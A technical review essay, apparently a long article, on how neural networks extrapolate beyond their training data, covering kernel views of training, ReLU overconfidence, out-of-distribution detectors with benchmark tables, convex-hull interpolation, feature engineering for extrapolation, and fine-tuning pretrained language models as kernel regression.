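Guo and colleagues also looked for extrapolation failure in small image classifiers. They trained one on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then plotted the tangent features of all ten digits using UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Only the digits used in training formed separate clusters. Even the 7s, some of which look like 1s, did not form their own cluster.

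They call this a sign of extrapolation failure, but the network could not have been expected to extrapolate correctly, because its training provided no information about the right answer for a 7. The plot does show that features learned for five digits don't neatly separate the other five. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a classifier could use.

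Printed digits are a fairer test because each belongs to a class the network learned from handwriting. After training on all ten handwritten digits, the network was relatively accurate on printed 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and poor on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy tended to be higher for classes whose printed and handwritten versions had more similar gradients. Guo and colleagues take the result as confirmation that performance degrades outside the training domain. It could equally count as partial success, since the network was relatively accurate on seven of the ten digits despite the unfamiliar style. There were only ten printed images per digit, so one image changes a digit's accuracy by ten percentage points.

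The last experiment compared handwritten digits with the letters M, N, U, V and A. After training, the gradients of the letters had uniformly low similarity to those of every digit. The letters again have no correct digit label, so this comparison cannot measure accuracy.

It also does not show that the training data have little influence on the output for a letter. Guo and colleagues normalised the similarities by dividing by the lengths of both gradients, while the path-kernel formula uses the gradients at full length. If a letter had a normalised similarity of 0.1 to some training digit but a gradient 20 times as long as usual, that digit would influence the letter's output twice as much as it would influence the output for an ordinary input with a similarity of 1.

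## Does a network signal that an input is unfamiliar?

A Gaussian process with a local kernel becomes less certain as an input moves away from its training data. For example, if it is trained on the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, its standard deviation is zero at the training inputs, 0.17 halfway between them, and 1.00 at $x = 5$, which is as large as it was before training. A ReLU classifier generally becomes more confident as an input moves away from its training data.

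### Why confidence grows with distance

Softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Far enough along any ray from the origin, each score of a ReLU network follows a straight line, so the gap between the top two scores usually keeps widening. If there are two classes and the gap at distance $t$ is $0.4t$, the favoured class has probability

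$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4t}}$$

which is 60% at $t = 1$, 88% at $t = 5$ and 99.97% at $t = 20$.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray, provided that no two classes have scores with identical slopes. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes this happen farther along the ray. In the example, dividing by 10 means that confidence reaches 99.97% at $t = 200$ instead of $t = 20$.

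They proved the opposite for a classifier whose scores come from Gaussian kernel machines. With $K$ classes and the kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$, every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $A = 10$, all ten probabilities lie between 9% and 11% once the input is 3.1 away from every training example.

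The ReLU theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because it requires inputs of unlimited size and pixel values have a limited range. Kang and colleagues found that image classifiers often drift towards a constant prediction instead. Even so, low confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models trained on ImageNet with detectors that use only the class scores. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. Confidence can also be low for familiar images, such as a photograph that contains several objects.

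### Uncertainty from the network's own kernel

One possible remedy is to put the network's kernel into a Gaussian process and use the variance to measure uncertainty. Bell and colleagues tried this with the exact path kernel of the small network that sorted points into three clusters. They computed the Gaussian process's class probabilities on a grid around the training data and found that in most directions the standard deviation fell with distance from the data, while the kernel values rose. (A caption in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* describes the plotted values as the kernel's predicted probabilities.) This is one toy problem, but one would expect this result from a kernel that grows with the size of its inputs.

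One such kernel is the ReLU tangent kernel without offsets. Under this kernel, the input $10x$ is ten times as similar to a training input $x$ as $x$ is to itself, so high similarity doesn't mean that two inputs are close.

The variance of the raw scores can still grow with distance, but softmax can hide this growth. Suppose a Gaussian process with the linear kernel $xx'$ models the gap between two classes' scores. Its only observation is a gap of 1 at $x = 1$, with noise of variance 0.01. The predicted gap is then $0.99x$, with a standard deviation of about $0.1x$. At $x = 1$, the favoured class has probability 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.02. At $x = 10$, the gap's standard deviation is ten times as large, but the favoured class has probability above 0.9999, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0001.

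Without the noise, the variance of the gap is zero everywhere, because this kernel allows only lines through the origin and one point determines the line. This certainty comes from an assumption about how the function continues, which was not checked against data. Although the exact path kernel is not linear, the same mechanism would explain why Bell and colleagues saw the pattern in most directions but not all, since softmax doesn't hide the growing variance where two classes' scores stay nearly tied.

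### Kernel PCA on learned features

A detector can instead compare a new input's features with those of the training data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training features vary most, and a detector can measure how much of a new input's features lies outside those directions. Kernel PCA does this after applying a kernel's feature map $\Phi$:

$$e(x) = \left\|(I - UU^{T})\,(\Phi(z) - \mu)\right\|$$

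Here $z$ is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, $\mu$ is the average of $\Phi(z)$ over the training data, and the columns of $U$ are the main directions. A large $e(x)$ marks the input as unfamiliar.

In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) rescale $z$ to length 1 and then apply a Gaussian kernel, which they approximate with random features. In an extended paper with the same main title, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) approximate the kernel by comparing each input with 2,048 stored training images, chosen because the network's class scores for them were low or evenly spread.

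The table gives their results for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, averaged over four OOD datasets of plants and animals, scenes and textures. The false-positive rate is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random ID image as more familiar than a random OOD image, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | False-positive rate | AUROC |
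|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Energy (log of the summed exponentiated scores) | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 54.0% | 85.0% |
| GradNorm (size of a loss gradient) | 40.7% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary PCA | 84.4% | 57.5% |
| Kernel PCA, 2024 | 48.6% | 87.5% |
| Kernel PCA, 2025 | 38.2% | 91.0% |
| ReAct (clips large activations) | 31.4% | 93.0% |
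| Kernel PCA, 2025, with ReAct | 15.3% | 96.8% |

The last row shows the best result in the 2025 comparison, ahead of 18.6% for GradOrth, a gradient method. The result depends heavily on the kernel. Without the rescaling step, a detector using the randomly approximated Gaussian kernel accepts 94.9% of OOD images. The improvement from 2024 to 2025 depends on which training images the detector stores, since storing randomly chosen ones gives 49.9%. The 2025 version of kernel PCA takes about 0.2 milliseconds per image and 83 MiB of storage, compared with 16 milliseconds and 20 GiB for the nearest-neighbour search.

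The advantage doesn't hold for every network. On a vision transformer, the 2025 detector accepted 41.9% of OOD images, compared with 39.9% when using the highest raw class score and 37.0% for NNGuide, a nearest-neighbour method. Combining the two kernel detectors lowered the rate to 32.2%, but the combination's AUROC of 88.6% was below NNGuide's 91.3%.

In a ReLU network without offsets, rescaling also prevents the detector from flagging an input for moving outwards along a ray. Multiplying the input by 10 multiplies its features by 10, and rescaling removes that difference, so the score stays the same. This matters because the network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves outwards.

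### Detectors that compare gradients

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applies PCA to gradients instead, which approximates kernel PCA with the tangent kernel. Gradients of examples in the same class become similar during training, so the method needs only the average gradient of each class. After subtracting the overall mean of these averages, it scores a new input by the share of its gradient's length that lies in their main directions.

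The score differs from distance to the training data in the earlier example of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained only on the input (1, 0). The gradient is the input itself, so without the subtraction the score is 1 at (100, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), which is much closer to the training input. If the true relationship bends somewhere between $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 100$, the prediction at (100, 0) can be wrong even though the score there is 1.

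Seleznova and colleagues prove that if ID features occupy only a subspace, any input whose features lie partly outside it must be OOD, as long as the feature map is continuous there. The rank gap of Guo and colleagues rests on a similar idea. In practice one has to estimate the subspace, and the guarantee then requires the squared score to be below

$$1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda - \varepsilon}$$

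where $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in the estimated covariance of the features and $\lambda$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the true one. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\lambda$, the threshold is 0.78. If it is a third, the threshold is zero and the theorem can't certify any input as OOD. A high score never certifies that an input is familiar.

On CIFAR-100, with a network pretrained on a larger dataset, GradPCA wrongly accepted 27.9% of OOD images as familiar. Detection by highest class probability wrongly accepted 69.0%, nearest neighbours 32.8% and the 2024 kernel PCA detector 23.1%, so GradPCA's tangent kernel was not the best kernel on this test. However, GradPCA had the highest average AUROC across six benchmarks. It stores one gradient vector per class and processes more than 100 ImageNet images per second.

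Bell's thesis derives a related detector from the path kernel. Training changes the output on a test input only through the part of the test gradient that lies in the span of the training gradients. The thesis therefore projects the test gradient onto the main directions of the training gradients from the last step and uses the length of the projection as the score. This requires one singular value decomposition of the training gradients. The only test, which the thesis calls a proof of concept, compares handwritten digits with clothing images. It includes a histogram of the scores but no error rates or competing detectors.

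The thesis also argues that several successful detectors, including GradNorm and ASH, implicitly project onto parts of this span. The argument is loose for ASH, which sets a network's smaller activations to zero, because ASH uses no statistics from the training data.

### When the features no longer contain the difference

If two inputs have identical features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to try to detect dogs as unfamiliar inputs. The training task didn't require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. A standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Similarly, the recursive feature machine that learned to ignore $x_2$ could no longer signal that a value of $x_2$ was unfamiliar.

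Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features retain by training a linear classifier on features labelled as ID or OOD. A real detector would not have these labels. On ImageNet and a set of similar images from other classes, the classifier's error was more than 5% even with features from a very large DINOv2 model, pretrained on internet-scale data without labels. They call this error irreducible, but it is only an estimate of the irreducible error, since a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear classifier cannot.

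Even when the features contain a difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a detector has to find it among many irrelevant directions. Using the OOD data to choose how many principal components to keep raised the distance detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But in one transformer, the components that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

The loss can be severe when all the training images come from one source. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors built on models trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits as familiar. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another. The paper proves that a representation that keeps only the information needed for the labels discards such shared features entirely.

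Real networks don't compress their inputs that completely. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied eight single-source datasets. On six of them, the effective number of directions in which the features varied was close to the number of classes. Yet in 28 of 30 tests on those six, OOD images had more of their features outside the main class directions than ID images did, though the difference was often too weak for standard detectors to use.

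### Where else the information might survive

Earlier layers must contain at least as much information as later ones, because the network computes the later features from them, but that information is harder to extract. When Fang and colleagues applied the 2025 detector to successive blocks of ResNet-50, its false-positive rate was 80.5% at the first block, 80.0% at the second, 61.6% at the third and 38.2% at the last. Early features also reflect many harmless differences between images, and the detector has no examples to show which differences matter.

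A separate pretrained network can supply information that the classifier discarded. In Yang and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a nearest-neighbour detector using frozen DINOv2 features accepted only 0.9% of images from other sources, but 79.7% of images of unknown classes from the same source. Yang and colleagues therefore use the pretrained features to reject foreign images and the classifier's own features to look for unknown classes. The 2026 paper instead trains the classifier to reproduce part of the DINOv2 features, which reduced the false-positive rates of three distance-based detectors on foreign images by 11 to 13 percentage points.

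Generative models learn the distribution of the inputs themselves, without labels that determine what to discard. Li and colleagues object that a low probability under the training distribution is not the same as being OOD. In their example, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact ID density separates them with an AUROC of 86%, while a score that treats smaller numbers as more familiar reaches 92%, although it would also treat $-5$ as very familiar. The example shows that the best detector depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive, but it is a weaker argument against density models in general. The experiments are stronger evidence against them, because generative models that fitted photographs of faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and a modern diffusion model also failed to detect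 OOD images.

Training a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps it detect others mainly when they resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images as keyboards, porcupines or neither, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of neither. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they trained a network to be uncertain on a set of outside images. This improved detection on most benchmarks with unseen classes, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

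Ensemble methods use disagreement among several trained networks as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues argue that this signal fades with more in-distribution data, because the data eventually determine the parameters. They confirmed the trend for a Bayesian last layer on top of one network's fixed features. However, more data don't determine parameters that have no effect on predictions for those data. Suppose several copies of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ start from independent standard normal weights and train only on inputs with $x_2 = 0$. Training determines $w_1$ but leaves $w_2$ at its random initial value, so their predictions at (0, 100) have a standard deviation of 100 regardless of the number of training examples.

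Weight decay would shrink $w_2$ towards zero in every copy and remove the disagreement. Separately trained deep networks may also discard the same features, since recognising airplanes, cats and trucks doesn't require telling cats from dogs.

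## When do features turn extrapolation into interpolation?

In the geometric sense, a model interpolates when its input falls inside the convex hull of the training inputs. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) concludes that test inputs practically never do so above about 100 dimensions. Modern image classifiers therefore almost never interpolate in this sense, yet they are accurate on ordinary test images. Calling an input "outside the training data" means little without specifying the space, and a change of features can bring a distant input close.

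### How many points it takes to surround a new one

Suppose $N$ training points and one new point all come from a uniform distribution over a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the others if

$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost surely inside if $N$ is larger than this. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points. The reason, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out, is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary. In 1,000 dimensions, the outermost 1% of a ball's radius contains 99.996% of its volume.

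Learned features don't eliminate extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues passed images through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 final features at random, and counted the test images that fell inside the convex hull of the training images in those features.

| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
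| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Having data on a low-dimensional curve or surface doesn't help either, unless it is flat. If 1,000 training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, any new point on the circle is outside their convex hull, although never more than 0.000005 away from it. If we describe the points by their angle instead, the new point lies between two neighbours. Balestriero and colleagues observed the same thing for a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions.

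### Objections to the hull

The circle also shows that the hull is a flawed measure of unfamiliarity. A point is either inside or outside the hull, but *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) notes that a prediction just outside it may still be trustworthy. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), a prediction inside the hull can be worse if the data around it are sparse. For example, a Gaussian kernel machine of width 1 trained on (0, 0) and (10, 10) predicts 9.95 at $x = 10.1$, outside the hull, and 0.00004 at $x = 5$, inside it. If the true rule is $y = x$, the correct values are 10.1 and 5, so only the prediction outside the hull is close.

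An image's distance from the convex hull of the training set is more informative than whether it lies inside the hull. Yousefzadeh (2021) found in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull, both in pixel space and in the 64 final features of a trained ResNet. But in pixel space the farthest test image was only about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training images are on average 4,838 units apart and the hull is 13,621 units across. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond it, as when a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 receives a handwritten digit.

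The main challenge to Balestriero and colleagues came from Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He compressed the 128 activations of a network's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that reduces its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Eight numbers, or even four, preserved the classifier's accuracy, and in these compressed spaces nearly all test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half did, so he could compare hull membership directly with distance to the nearest training example. Distance predicted far better whether the network would be right.

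The first of these findings is partly due to the small number of dimensions, since even ten randomly chosen features put at least 90% of test images inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues also warn that compressing data can make extrapolation look like interpolation. For example, no corner of a hypercube lies in the hull of the other corners, but popular methods for plotting such data in two dimensions place many corners among the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's finding about distance is stronger evidence that these networks work best near known examples. However, it covers only ID test images, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes much farther out.

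*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that most predictions are close to interpolation along the surface on which the data lie, but are extrapolation in that their inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data. That seems right, so neither label is enough to tell whether a prediction is reliable.

### Functions that agree on the training data

Choosing a space says which inputs are near the training data, but not how the target function continues beyond them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, analysed how much the data can reveal about this. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be two candidate functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training window is $\varepsilon_W$. One of them generated $n$ labels, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. No test that uses only these data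 can guarantee to identify the right candidate with probability greater than

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see where this comes from, note that each candidate gives a list of $n$ expected labels, and the two lists are typically about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_W$ apart. The best test picks the list closer to the observed labels. It goes wrong when the noise carries the labels more than halfway from one list to the other.

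If $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_W$ is much smaller than $\sigma$, the bound is close to 50%, and no test does much better than a coin toss. This applies to comparing training losses and also to cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and scores each candidate on it. When the condition fails, the bound rises towards 100% and no longer limits how well a test can do.

Aguilar and colleagues compare $\sin x$ with the degree-9 polynomial formed by the first five terms of its Taylor series. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ their root-mean-square difference is 0.0016, but at $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the labels come from that interval and have noise of standard deviation 0.1, the probability of correctly identifying which function produced them is at most 53% with 100 labels and 79% with 10,000. Reaching 95% takes at least 42,000 labels. Enough data from the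 interval would eventually make it possible to distinguish the two functions, so the obstacle is practical rather than absolute.

Labels from just outside the window are much more informative. At $x = 4$ the two functions differ by 0.095, and twelve labels there are enough for 95%. Aguilar and colleagues therefore suggest holding out the edge of the available data, instead of a random part, when choosing between sets of features. In 300 trials with a sine target and four candidate sets, ordinary cross-validation chose the right set 244 times and a polynomial the other 56 times. Validation at the edge chose the right set every time. However, it can only distinguish candidates that have begun to diverge at the edge, so it would miss a relationship that changes farther out.

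How much the candidates can diverge also depends on which functions we consider. For example, if we know that the output never exceeds 10, we can rule out the polynomial. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for sufficiently regular functions on suitable domains, the error beyond the training distribution shrinks at an explicit rate. In one dimension, keeping extrapolation stable means that its error falls only as a power of the amount of data, while in-distribution error falls exponentially. These results don't contradict the bound, because the regularity is an assumption added to the data.

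### One network, two sets of features

Features are another way to add an assumption. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks, with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units, on $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. One network received $x$ and the other the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. The researchers measured the average error as a percentage of the average size of the correct output, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 100%.

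Both networks had an ID error of 0.3%. On the OOD inputs, the network with raw inputs had an error of 155.9%, while the other's error stayed at 0.3%. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data that predicts from a set of examples without changing its weights, had an error of 226.2% with raw inputs and 0.1% with the sine and cosine.

The two errors match because any function of $(\sin x, \cos x)$ repeats every $2\pi$. Each test input has exactly the same features as an input from the training window, so the models make the same predictions and the same mistakes there. A kernel machine would behave in the same way. The Gaussian kernel of width 1 on these features is

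$$K(x,x') = e^{\cos(x-x')-1}$$

Under this kernel, two inputs $2\pi$ apart have a similarity of 1, compared with about 0.000000003 on the raw inputs. The new features place every input on a circle, where a new point can be extremely close to the training points but is almost never inside their hull, so this still isn't interpolation in the hull sense.

This experiment clearly shows that features can decide the outcome, but the case is easy because one of the two features is the target function. It also does not illustrate the bound, because the labels had no noise and the raw network's predictions were far from both the sine and the polynomial. They levelled off, as tanh networks' outputs tend to. If the polynomial had been the true continuation, the sine and cosine features would have given an error of 99.8%.

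Slightly wrong features can be hard to spot because they can raise OOD error without raising ID error. In a benchmark with periodic functions of several angles, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. For two angles, its OOD error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for exact features and 0.554 for raw inputs. Its ID error was 0.004, half that of the network with exact features. Providing exact features for only some of the angles can also increase OOD error. With four interacting angles, the error was 0.599 when two had exact features and the others were raw inputs, compared with 0.353 for raw inputs alone.

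A network may not find the right frequencies through training. When Aguilar and colleagues made the frequencies trainable, the OOD error for two angles was still 0.509, compared with 0.003 for the exact features in the same comparison. The recursive feature machine in the fifth section could learn that a coordinate was irrelevant because that coordinate varied in the training data, but a wrong frequency may not raise the ID error at all.

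### When the right features are not enough

In a second experiment, Aguilar and colleagues generated noisy values of $x^2$ for inputs between 1 and 2 and tested models between 2 and 10. The natural features here are logarithms, because $\log y = 2\log x$ is a straight line. Linear regression on the logarithms extrapolated well, but a network and TabPFN did not. The same happened with planets outside the solar system. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period $T$ depends on its distance $a$ from its star and the star's mass $M$:

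$$\log T = 1.5 \log a - 0.5 \log M + \text{constant}$$

The models trained on 1,881 planets that orbit their stars within half the Earth-Sun distance, and the out-of-distribution test used 481 planets that orbit farther out.

| Task | Features | Model | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | Logarithms | Linear regression | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| $x^2$ | Logarithms | Network | 1.4% | 83.3% |
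| $x^2$ | Logarithms | TabPFN | 1.3% | 85.4% |
| Planets | Logarithms | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Planets | Logarithms | Network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Planets | Logarithms | TabPFN | 4.3% | 27.6% |
| Planets | Raw values | Network | 6.9% | 79.0% |

For the planets, linear regression recovered exponents of 1.493 and $-0.493$. The logarithms helped the network only a little, because they bring the test inputs closer to the training range but not inside it. In the first task, $\log x$ runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test, so the model still has to extrapolate, though now along a straight line. TabPFN's predictions stay within the range of its training labels. A model that predicted 4, the largest noise-free training label, for every test input would have an error of about 90%, not much worse than TabPFN's 85.4%. ReLU units might suit this problem better than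 tanh units, which level off.

The sine and cosine help by mapping new inputs onto old ones, so almost any model that fits the training data will work. The logarithms help by making the target simple, but the model must still extend that simple pattern correctly beyond the training data.

Even in the first case, the training data must cover the feature space. In the periodic-function benchmark, Aguilar and colleagues estimate that learning a target in which all $d$ angles interact requires roughly $4^d$ examples. With the exact features for four angles, the OOD $R^2$ was $-0.78$ after 81 examples, 0.66 after 256 and 0.99 after 625.

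All these tasks have a known formula. People rarely have one for images, but less exact knowledge may be enough. Aguilar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to find tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.998 on new images from those hospitals and 0.754 on images from another hospital, whose stains have different colours. They then used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to convert every image to a common stain, and the AUROC at the new hospital rose to 0.984.

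The physics was unnecessary. Giving each image's colour channels the same average and spread raised the score to 0.987, whereas applying one random colour change to all the images lowered it to 0.631. The improvement came from removing colour differences between images. This works only because overall colour is little help in judging whether a patch contains a tumour, and people supplied that knowledge.

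### Learning to fill in a shape

Aguilar and colleagues mostly chose the features by hand. Courtois and colleagues asked whether training could find an exact algorithm that the architecture can carry out. They trained a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several scales, to fill in a shape from its outline. On test shapes from the same generator, the predicted and correct shapes overlapped by 99.80% (their shared area divided by the total area they cover together). The network also handled some tricky shapes it had not seen, but on an even more complex one the overlap was 51%.

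They argue that a network with the right algorithm would have filled this shape too. That is correct, but it is one example, and gradient descent may not have caused the failure. Their algorithm scans each row from left to right and fills a pixel if the number of outline pixels so far is odd. This fails even on a square, because every pixel along the top edge belongs to the outline, so the count alternates between odd and even. A more complicated version of the rule would work, but the experiment does not show that this U-Net could carry it out.

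The one-dimensional version avoids the difficulty. The input is a row of 128 cells, some of them marked, and an output cell is 1 if the number of marks up to and including that cell is odd. If only cells 3 and 7 are marked, output cells 3 to 6 are 1 and the rest are 0. No method that copies the output of similar inputs can do this well, because adding a mark in the first cell reverses every output cell.

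Courtois and colleagues built a network for this task from a single operation. For two cells $u$ and $v$ with values 0 or 1, the sum is odd exactly when

$$\max(0, u-v) + \max(0, v-u) = 1$$

A small ReLU layer can compute each pairwise combination, and seven rounds of these cover all 128 cells. The network was trained on 10,000 of the more than $10^{14}$ possible inputs with ten marks. Its error on inputs with 20 marks was $10^{-7}$.

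Small changes to the network spoiled this result. Two channels per layer are enough to represent the solution, but with fewer than eight, the network found it only when its starting weights were close to the right ones. Widening the reach of one layer stopped the network from converging. A network with extra layers between the original ones converged to an approximate solution. After training on ten marks, its error was $10^{-3}$ on ten marks, $10^{-2}$ on 20 and $10^{-4}$ on four. The error therefore grew with the number of marks, whether or not the network had trained on that number.

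### Can one theorem explain both outcomes?

Courtois and colleagues argue that these results support Domingos, especially the harm done by small changes to the architecture. But the theorem and Domingos's interpretation of it need separate tests, and the experiments bear on each differently.

On Domingos's reading, accuracy should fall with distance from the training data. The U-Net's failure on the complex shape fits this prediction, and so does the larger network's error on 20 marks. The purpose-built network's error of $10^{-7}$ on 20 marks fits only if we measure distance in the network's own features. But then we can no longer predict failure just because an input looks different from the training data.

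The theorem can't be used to predict either result, because its conditions don't distinguish the network that solved the task from the one that only approximated it. If its formula applies to one network, it also applies to the other. A property both networks share can't explain why their results differ, so the failures are not evidence that the kernel form causes failure.

The architecture is a better explanation. The purpose-built network applies the same operation to pairs of cells in every round, and a pair of zeros and ones can take only four values. An input with 20 marks is new as a whole, but every pair in it occurred many times in training, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate at the level of pairs. The sine and cosine have a similar effect in Aguilar and colleagues' experiment. The larger network's extra layers let it use other patterns, which can work for ten marks and be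 less accurate for 20. Xu and colleagues similarly found that graph networks extrapolate when their architecture matches the algorithm. Architecture is only part of the explanation, because the narrow networks also had the right architecture and still failed to train.

The training method can also affect whether a network succeeds on new inputs. Courtois and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a simpler task, with two marks in 64 cells, to decide whether the central cell lies between the marks. After 1,024 examples, it was right on all 2,016 possible inputs. With more than two marks, networks trained by plain gradient descent lost accuracy outside the training set, and switching to Adam fixed this. The later theorems of Guo and colleagues cover Adam too, so a kernel formula now describes both the training runs that failed on new inputs and those that succeeded.

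## Do large pretrained models escape the limits of interpolation?

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Fine-tuning then adjusts its weights on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to classify film reviews or to refuse dangerous requests. The features the model uses on an unfamiliar input therefore come mostly from pretraining rather than from the examples for its current task.

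### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

The linear approximation in the second section applies near any starting weights, including pretrained ones. If it stays accurate during fine-tuning, the result is the pretrained model plus a kernel regression on its errors, using the pretrained model's tangent kernel. This is lazy training with a kernel that already reflects a great deal of data.

In the model $f(x) = uvx$, the kernel view of fine-tuning is accurate only if the new task is close to what the model already does. Suppose pretraining has brought both weights to $\sqrt{2}$, so the model computes $2x$. If we fine-tune it on the pair (1, 2.2), both weights rise from 1.41 to 1.48 and the kernel's factor $u^2+v^2$ grows only from 4 to 4.4. If we fine-tune it on (1, $-2$) instead, gradient flow keeps the weights equal, so their product can't become negative. The output and the kernel both shrink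 to zero, whereas regression with the starting kernel would have reached $-2$.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) compared kernel regression with fine-tuning on RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. The comparison used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. A prompt turned each task into filling a blank. After a film review, for example, the model had to complete "It was" with "great" or "terrible". Kernel regression performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks.

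Fine-tuning may not behave like a kernel machine even when the kernel scores well, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel changed little. Eight tasks consistently passed every test, though the thresholds were lenient and chosen by hand. The table shows accuracy on four of the tasks with 64 examples per class.

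| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The prompt seems to matter a great deal. For the question types it was just a colon, which indicated little about the task. On some tasks, the kernel was within 3 points of fine-tuning with a prompt but as many as 16 points behind without one. Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning becomes linear as width grows if an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the prompted task. But the theory doesn't explain why the kernel did poorly on SNLI, where RoBERTa did much better than chance before any fine-tuning.

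They also used the kernel to explain low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer parameters. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. At the start of training, this replaces each example's gradient with a random projection into fewer dimensions. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so the tangent kernel barely changes. If fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression, LoRA should give about the same result as training every weight.

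### Newer models and a practical use

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that earlier work mostly assumed that the weights stay close to their pretrained values. They enforce this with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared distance from those values, and prove that after training for time $t$

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le 2LE\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

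where $E$ is the size of the pretrained model's error on the new data and $L$ limits how fast the outputs change with the weights. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the last factor never exceeds 10, but without a penalty it equals $t$ and grows without limit. Their bound on the gap between the network and its linearised version still grows with training time, and they note that too strong a penalty can harm performance. So the theorems show how to hold fine-tuning near the linear regime, and leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning stays there by itself.

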